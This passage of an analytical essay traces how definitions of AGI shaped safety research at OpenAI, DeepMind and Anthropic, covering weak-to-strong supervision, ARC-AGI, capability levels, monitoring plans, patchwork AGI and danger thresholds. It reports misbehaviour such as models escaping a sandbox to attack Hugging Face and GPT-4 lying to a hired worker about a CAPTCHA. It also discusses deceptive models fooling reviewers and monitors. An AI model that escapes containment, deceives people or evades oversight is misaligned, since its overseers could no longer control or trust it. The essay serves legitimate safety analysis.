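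That choice shaped the research. OpenAI trained its models partly by having people rate their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. People often can when a system is about as capable as they are, but a superintelligence might write a million lines of code that nobody could check. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use a lot of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems.

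No superhuman model was available to experiment on, so Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues on the team had a weak model supervise a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to do a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained GPT-4 on these labels, mistakes included.
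4. They compared GPT-4's accuracy with the small model's, and with the accuracy GPT-4 reached when they trained it on correct labels.

Suppose the small model scores 60 percent, and GPT-4 scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels. GPT-4 has then recovered half of the gap. In the experiments on language tasks, it typically recovered about half, so it wasn't simply copying its supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where the labels disagreed, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5.

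The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products. Burns and colleagues also warned that the comparison might be too easy. GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of it relevant to these tasks, while a superhuman system may need abilities that no person has demonstrated.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from October 2026, lists three more safety teams that OpenAI later dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Closing the team didn't necessarily end its work. In June 2024 OpenAI published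 research on CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code. Leike was a co-author and went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

The Superalignment team is fairly strong evidence that a named target can set the scope of research, because its founders explained why they chose superintelligence and which problem followed from it. Leike said he left over priorities and resources, not the definition of AGI.

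### AGI as one point in a series

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once thought of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now thought the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

OpenAI's 2025 statement was less of a change than it sounded. The company had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in 2023, and even in the Charter it expected AI to have a broad effect on society before AGI. The statement's conclusion about safety was sharper. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, but if AGI will arrive in a single jump, they can only rehearse for it by treating today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2019,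 when it at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

OpenAI calls this strategy iterative deployment. It releases each model, sees how the model fails and how people abuse it, and uses what it learns on the next one. In 2023 it had also argued that a gradual transition would let people and governments adapt and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes this approach to safety as more practical than planning for theoretical scenarios.

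The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI was improving exponentially, and that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. He thought the GPT-2 episode showed the danger, because people remembered that OpenAI had looked silly and didn't ask exactly why the decision had been a mistake.

Another gap in OpenAI's argument is that a safeguard can fail suddenly even when models improve gradually. Suppose reviewers read each model's work to catch attempts to deceive them. They might succeed with ten models in a row, each slightly better than the last, and become more confident in the method. It could then fail with the eleventh because that model is the first that can deceive them without leaving a trace.

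Releasing models gradually also doesn't help with what they do before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but hadn't understood what it meant. OpenAI did learn from the attack, and in August it announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training, but only after its models had attacked another company.

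As AGI became one point among many, superintelligence replaced it as the level that called for special caution. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It said that obviously nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself.

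### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses "AGI" twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, though it is about twice as long. Altman uses the term once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts", and doesn't define it.

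Most of the text is about who will have access to AI and who will control it. Altman wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) connects this with a blog post from the same month, in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds that power.

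The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman didn't mention the alternative of many competing providers. If decentralisation only means that everyone can use AI, OpenAI can be the sole provider and still call the result decentralised. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reads the document as a shift from the dangers of a future AGI to disputes OpenAI already faces over work, wealth and its own power.

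Most of the risks Altman names are specific. A model might help someone create a new pathogen, so society needs defences that work against any pathogen. Models are getting better at hacking, so people should quickly use them to secure important software. Neither example depends on whether the model is AGI. He mentions technical alignment only briefly.

The promise to stop and assist is gone. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise in one way, since it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, or when no single project is. But it is an expectation rather than a commitment. There is no example of what would trigger it, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival for a few months and then go back to competing.

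OpenAI still uses the term AGI in its official language. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in its tax filings and found that from 2021 they referred to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The latest filing instead gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that this version also drops the word "safely", which had been in every earlier filing. The new wording nearly matches the Charter's mission sentence, which also lacks "safely". However, the Charter's next sentence commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

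### Whether the Charter is still in force

OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter. It was still on the company's website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September with the stop-and-assist clause intact. But in its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

The Charter used to have a firmer legal position. *Not For Private Gain* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier commercial company, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". In October 2025 OpenAI replaced that company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change.

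The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is slightly stronger because it lists using the Charter's principles among OpenAI's commitments, whereas California's text expressly requires only publication.

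Neither document mentions the stop-and-assist clause. California also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but the list doesn't include changes to the Charter. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the Charter's survival as a renewed commitment to the clause. It added that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

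The Charter therefore remains in force as a published statement of principles that OpenAI can't abandon without risking a dispute with two states. It is much more doubtful that anyone could use it to make OpenAI stop competing. The attorneys general could ask how the company interprets the clause, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to explain in its first annual report whether it still stands by the promise and how it would carry it out.

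### What other laboratories call their goal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he instead used "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

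In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei derived a list of risks from this picture by asking what a national security adviser would worry about if such a country suddenly appeared. It might turn on everyone else, help terrorists, help a dictator seize power, or put people out of work, and its discoveries might destabilise society in unforeseen ways. Researchers had already studied all of these risks, but the comparison with a country groups misuse and political risks with misalignment. The Charter's definition doesn't include large numbers of copies, though they would account for much of the danger of such a system.

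Google DeepMind has kept the term AGI and tried to make it more precise with the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A machine that did most paid work but couldn't come up with an original scientific theory would not qualify.

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and make it openly available. In July 2025 he changed the goal to "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each user pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with other companies' aim of directing superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, which seems to criticize goals such as the one in OpenAI's Charter. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be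 careful about what it released openly.

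## Levels and breadth of ability, 2019 to 2026

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The employment test and OpenAI's Charter both judge a machine by what it can already do. François Chollet, a software engineer at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's designers did with chess, or by training it on an enormous amount of data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

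Chollet also described an extreme case in which a program stores a good response to every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, looks up the closest match. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game just by looking up stored responses.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his formula, leaving out the weights and averages, a system's score on a task it has learned is:

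generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice doesn't reveal. Suppose two systems learn a game equally well, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. A system that needs 0.2 of experience scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while one that needs 1.1 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

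Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. Unlike them, Chollet thought that intelligence only makes sense for a chosen range of tasks. For general AI he chose the human range, and he wanted test takers to start with roughly the knowledge that people are born with. He took his list of that knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It holds that babies already assume that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things act on purpose, and that small numbers and simple shapes behave in regular ways.

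### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

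The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the history of the tests in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winners of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of operations written by people. Language models did badly for years while improving on most other tests. They began to succeed only in late 2024, when OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winning competition entry that year scored 24 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026.

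The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles accounts for part of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. That would be Chollet's second way of buying skill. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much it helped.

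*PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on close variants. Aguilera Briones doubts that even real skill at these puzzles would amount to general intelligence, since the puzzles are all of one abstract kind.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Each game has a 64-by-64 grid, a few controls and several levels, but no instructions or stated goal. The foundation now defined AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and just as efficiently.

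The score depends on how many actions the AI takes, and thinking does not count as an action. For each level, the foundation divides a good human player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 gets 25 percent, and one that needed 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40 percent.

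At release, the best model scored 0.5 percent, while the foundation reported that people could solve every game. That comparison somewhat overstates human ability, because a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and a typical person might well fail some of the games. Squaring also sharply lowers the scores of slow AIs, so one that finished every level with four times as many actions would score only about 6 percent.

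ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent by September. How much of such a score is due to the model, and how much to the software around it, called a harness, is disputed. In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses while looking at only three of the games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0 on a third game. ARC Prize concluded that a score achieved with a harness built for the test mostly measures the intelligence of the harness's designers.

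That argument is weaker for general-purpose features. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long, which would be useful in almost any long task. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system that people will use, but concede that this is a bit like saying someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator.

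The games also matter for safety because they reward a system for working out a goal that nobody has stated. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed "alignment" among the abilities they would require, along with exploration and planning. A game has one right answer, but in other settings a system that is good at inferring how people will score its work may also be good at finding ways to score highly without doing what they wanted.

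### A grid of levels

Chollet's definition has no obvious place for a machine that learns slowly but already does most things well. In their 2023 Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues instead graded what a system can do. They reviewed nine definitions, including Turing's, Gubrud's and the one in OpenAI's Charter, and proposed a series of levels modelled on those for self-driving cars:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
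|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

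Superintelligence is the general version of Level 5. A system qualifies for a level once it can do the tasks, even if the law or public opinion prevents its use. Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions on the grid. They thought the Charter's definition was closest to Virtuoso AGI and that Competent AGI matched many of the others.

Morris and colleagues required a general system to meet the standard on most non-physical tasks, but didn't settle which tasks or how many. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 70 percent of tasks and below the median on the rest. It is Virtuoso AGI if 70 percent is enough, but only Emerging AGI, three levels lower, if the requirement is 90 percent. Morris and colleagues expected the requirement to be very high but less than 100 percent, and left others to build a test. The graded scale of breadth in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and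 Governance* would at least show that such a system had mastered a large share of the tasks.

Morris and colleagues expected the main dangers to change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, they thought most risks would come from what people do with the system. Expert AGI might put many people out of work, and at the top two levels a machine might deceive operators whom it outperforms. Their separate scale of autonomy has its own risks:

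| Autonomy level | The AI's role | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Those that already exist |
| 1 | Tool | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4 | Expert that leads the work | Widespread ennui, mass job losses, a decline in people's sense of being special |
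| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues thought Level 5 autonomy, meaning fully autonomous AI, would probably become practical with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Companies released agents well before anyone had shown that a model was in the top 1 percent at most kinds of work. They had also assumed that a fully autonomous AI would behave well without constant supervision and know when to consult a person. That is a sensible condition for full autonomy, but developers can ignore it.

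### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

A level combines many abilities into one grade. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *A Definition of AGI* to test ten abilities separately, with each worth 10 percent of a total score. A score of 100 percent means AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took most of the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

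| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. GPT-5 could recall a great deal from its training, but it couldn't retain what it learned from new experiences. A system with full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90 percent and could still be useless in a job where it had to remember what happened last week. Adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Multiplying them would be the opposite extreme,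 since the zero for memory storage would give both models a total of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasise breadth, but the total also depends on how they divided up the abilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people mostly learn at school. It earned only 28 of the other 70, or 40 percent. Chollet had argued in 2019 that tests of general AI should leave out learned abilities such as reading, and shouldn't treat psychologists' lists of human abilities as a strict template. By his standard, half of GPT-5's total reflects its training more than its intelligence. But Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the versatility of a well-educated adult, which someone who couldn't read would hardly have.

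Burnell and colleagues criticise both Chollet's and Hendrycks's measures for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. They report results for their own ten faculties as a profile, with no total score. In this profile, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others. A profile shows a zero that a total could hide, but it lacks the single number that makes Hendrycks and colleagues' scale easy to follow.

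The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, and developers have since given models more ways to keep notes between steps or sessions. Whether notes count as memory is much the same question as whether a harness counts as part of the model. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that looks up historical facts on the internet demonstrates search rather than memory. The distinction between notes and memory may matter less for safety, because a misaligned system could use either to continue a plan from one day to the next, although people can read the notes if the system writes them plainly.

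Several of Hendrycks's co-authors work on AI safety, including Omohundro and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their paper mainly proposes a way to measure progress, though, and there is little sign that the score has determined what safety researchers study.

### DeepMind's plan for Level 4

The levels had a clearer influence at Google DeepMind. When Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 for their April 2025 safety plan, under the name "Exceptional AGI", they also published their reasons for covering some risks and leaving out others. They faced a dilemma. Waiting for clear evidence of a severe danger could be disastrous, but research on a danger that is still remote may produce safeguards that turn out to be useless. They therefore worked on risks from abilities they could foresee and deferred the rest:

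| Subject | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, agents and reasoning models | Cover | The same general methods of oversight apply to all of them |
| Ideas that people can't easily understand | Cover | AI can help people check work somewhat beyond their own ability |
| AI that does AI research as people do | Cover | It is foreseeable, and the usual defences against misalignment apply |
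| AI that edits its own weights, the numbers it learned in training | Defer | They didn't expect it in the foreseeable future |
| Goal drift | Defer | Models weren't good enough at learning after training |
| Novel risks of superintelligence | Defer | Nobody knows what new abilities it would have |
| Mistakes | Exclude | Ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
| Structural risks, from many actors together | Exclude | They often need new norms or institutions |

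They also left out governance, while calling it at least as important as the technical work, because a developer can't settle it alone.

The choice of a high level matters most for oversight. At the 99th percentile, a system will often be better at a task than the person checking its work, so developers already face the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team took on. Much of the plan concerns "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judge chooses the better one. In case training fails, the plan treats the model like an employee who might be working against the company. It limits what the model can access, and a monitor that needs little compute passes suspicious behaviour to a more capable one.

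Still, Level 4 alone didn't determine the plan's scope. Shah and colleagues call it illustrative, since different harms require different abilities, which don't all appear at a single level. They also cover some ideas beyond human understanding, though a system could reach the 99th percentile without having such ideas. Most of their reasons for deferring a risk concern how soon an ability is likely to arrive. This makes it more likely that they settled the scope first and then picked a level to fit. The plan is nevertheless the best-documented case of a definition of AGI helping to set a research agenda.

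Shah and colleagues' decision to defer the problem of goal drift most needs another look. A system that keeps learning may come to understand the world in new terms, and its goals may change as a result. For instance, a system trained to keep customers happy might form a different idea of happiness, and its earlier safety training might no longer work. Shah and colleagues deferred this problem partly because AI lagged far behind people at learning on the spot, and they cited ARC-AGI as a test of that skill. They also thought that the design of current models limited how much step-by-step reasoning the models could do.

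The plan advised researchers to keep watching this ability, and scores on all three ARC-AGI tests have since risen sharply. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise on the first two, but it is a less convincing explanation for ARC-AGI-3, whose designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. By the plan's own reasoning, goal drift now deserves attention sooner than expected. Chollet's definition also somewhat influenced the agenda, through a test that made goal drift look remote.

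For superintelligence, the plan relies on bootstrapping, where each generation of aligned systems helps align the next. This works only if training produces systems that really try to help. Access limits and monitors might stop a misaligned system from doing severe damage, but they can't make it do good research. People may also find it hard to tell when such a system is sabotaging their research.

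### AGI made of many systems

In DeepMind's April plan, Shah and colleagues assumed that dangerous abilities would appear in individual models from large developers. They acknowledged, citing Drexler, that such abilities might instead arise from a combination of parts, each easy for someone else to reproduce, in which case safeguards on any one part would achieve little. In December 2025, another DeepMind group, including one person who had co-written the April plan, started from this possibility.

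Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people can routinely do, but argue that the first such system may be a network of agents that individually fall short. They call this "patchwork AGI". Their example is a financial report:

1. One agent takes on the job and divides it up.
2. A second searches for news and company filings.
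3. A third extracts the figures from the filings.
4. A fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. The first agent combines the results into a report.

None of the agents could have written the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because businesses will often prefer cheaper specialists to the most capable model for routine work. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", more like an economy than a machine. It might also arrive without anyone noticing, since there would be no single model to test. A program that assigned tasks better could produce it suddenly, even if the agents themselves had not improved. The warning signs Tomašev and colleagues suggest are groups of agents that complete much harder tasks than their members can, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

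This picture changes what safety researchers have to study. The developer of a single AGI can test it, retrain it or keep it from the public. When the agents belong to many companies, no developer can do that for the whole network, and agents that are safe individually may still collude or set off a chain of failures. Tomašev and colleagues therefore put most weight on the rules of the market in which agents trade services. Some of their proposals come from finance and environmental economics:

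- An agent deposits a bond before taking on a high-stakes task and loses it if a reviewer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- An agent pays a fee for adding redundant text to a shared database, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.
- Circuit breakers slow or halt activity when it rises abnormally fast, as they do on stock exchanges.
- Certified safe agents can charge more, since otherwise the cost of safety checks would drive them out of business.

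Three other layers of defence support the market rules: minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and laws on matters such as liability and insurance. Structural risks, which the April plan excluded, are now the main subject.

The new definition probably did not produce this agenda. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper with the same lead author, had proposed "sandbox economies" for AI agents three months earlier, in September 2025. The idea of patchwork AGI seems to have given an existing proposal a more urgent purpose.

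The September paper also shows how hard the proposal would be to carry out. It classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and by how freely they exchange goods and information with the human economy. An undesigned economy with no barriers would be AI agents taking part in ordinary business, which is what will happen by default. Someone would have to persuade or force companies to put their agents behind a barrier. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the barrier would make agents less useful, because their value comes from what they do in the real world, and every channel that lets them act there could also let harm spread.

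Their defences also depend on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses a given attack 10 percent of the time, all four will miss it once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 10 if the same flaw defeats every layer. Tomašev and colleagues expect that many agents may be copies of one model, and consider this an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share weaknesses, so if the agents monitoring the market are copies of those trading in it, a trick that works on one may well work on all of them.

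## Separate thresholds for separate dangers, 2023 to 2026

A model can be expert in one field and poor in most others, so it may become dangerous long before it counts as AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the top danger level for hacking and the level below that for biology and chemistry. Astra reached neither level for improving AI. If OpenAI's safeguards had depended on whether a model was AGI, the company would have had to decide whether Astra qualified before choosing which safeguards to apply.

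In *A Definition of AGI*, besides their ten-ability score, Hendrycks and colleagues list seven kinds of strategically important AI, some of which could arrive before or after AGI. OpenAI's safety framework has thresholds for three of them:

| Kind | What it can do | Nearest item in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Biological and chemical threshold |
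| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity threshold |
| Self-sustaining AI | Run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | Under study, no threshold |
| AGI | Match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | None |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI, without people | AI self-improvement threshold |
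| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest | None |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | None |

The order is partly fixed, since a superintelligence would have to be AGI or very close to it. But a system could do AI research without being AGI, because it might be unable to follow a rhythm, which is part of one of the ten abilities. A system could also be AGI without posing the dangers higher up the table, since hardly any well-educated adult could engineer a pathogen.

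### The first tests for dangerous abilities

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do great harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. They listed nine dangerous abilities a model might have, including hacking, persuasion, acquiring weapons, developing AI and spreading copies of itself.

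The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Developers therefore don't have to prove misalignment first, which is much harder than testing whether a model can write code to attack a browser.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tried a test of this kind on GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. Its researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could earn money, copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. It couldn't, but with their help it told a worker hired online that it had poor eyesight and persuaded the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The team that ran the test later became METR.

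The same team argued for policies that would set in advance which safeguards each ability would require, because a test result alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

### What the frameworks require

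OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High threshold in a field if it could make an existing danger much worse, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat without human help |
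| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on such targets given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

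"Counterfactual" here means beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

At High, OpenAI must tighten its security controls in all three fields. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and in cybersecurity it needs safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely inside the company. At Critical in any field, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

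Developers watch for automated AI research because it might bring every other danger forward. It is an unusual threshold, since the ability itself harms nobody. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. The threshold turns Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into something that a company can try to measure.

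OpenAI gives two alternative tests for Critical self-improvement. One is a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is that the company could sustain progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. At that rate, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take only four weeks. With the second test, OpenAI could detect the danger very late. If it waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, it would have built three new generations of models by then.

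Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make them. The research threshold covers AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. The February version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The new policy instead relies on published plans and regular risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

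Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has thresholds for models that give attackers enough help in biology or hacking to cause severe additional harm. It has two more for AI research. A model reaches the first if it has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at a similar cost. When a model reaches any of these thresholds, the framework calls for better protection against theft and, before release, a written case that the risk is acceptable. For the research thresholds, it also calls for that case before DeepMind uses the model widely inside Google.

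These policies show how a definition can create research, because someone has to devise a test for each threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, introduces three biology tests for the Critical threshold. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals, and OpenAI compares the predictions with unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the pass marks, which it calls preliminary.

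### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

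Some of the evidence came from automated tests. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but it may have memorized some of the answers. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

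OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but couldn't give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

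Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the company didn't have to rate Astra as Critical on this evidence. It chose the more cautious rating. Because the framework makes the rating a "holistic judgment", another company with the same rule and evidence could have cited Irregular's results and rated the model High to avoid the extra duties.

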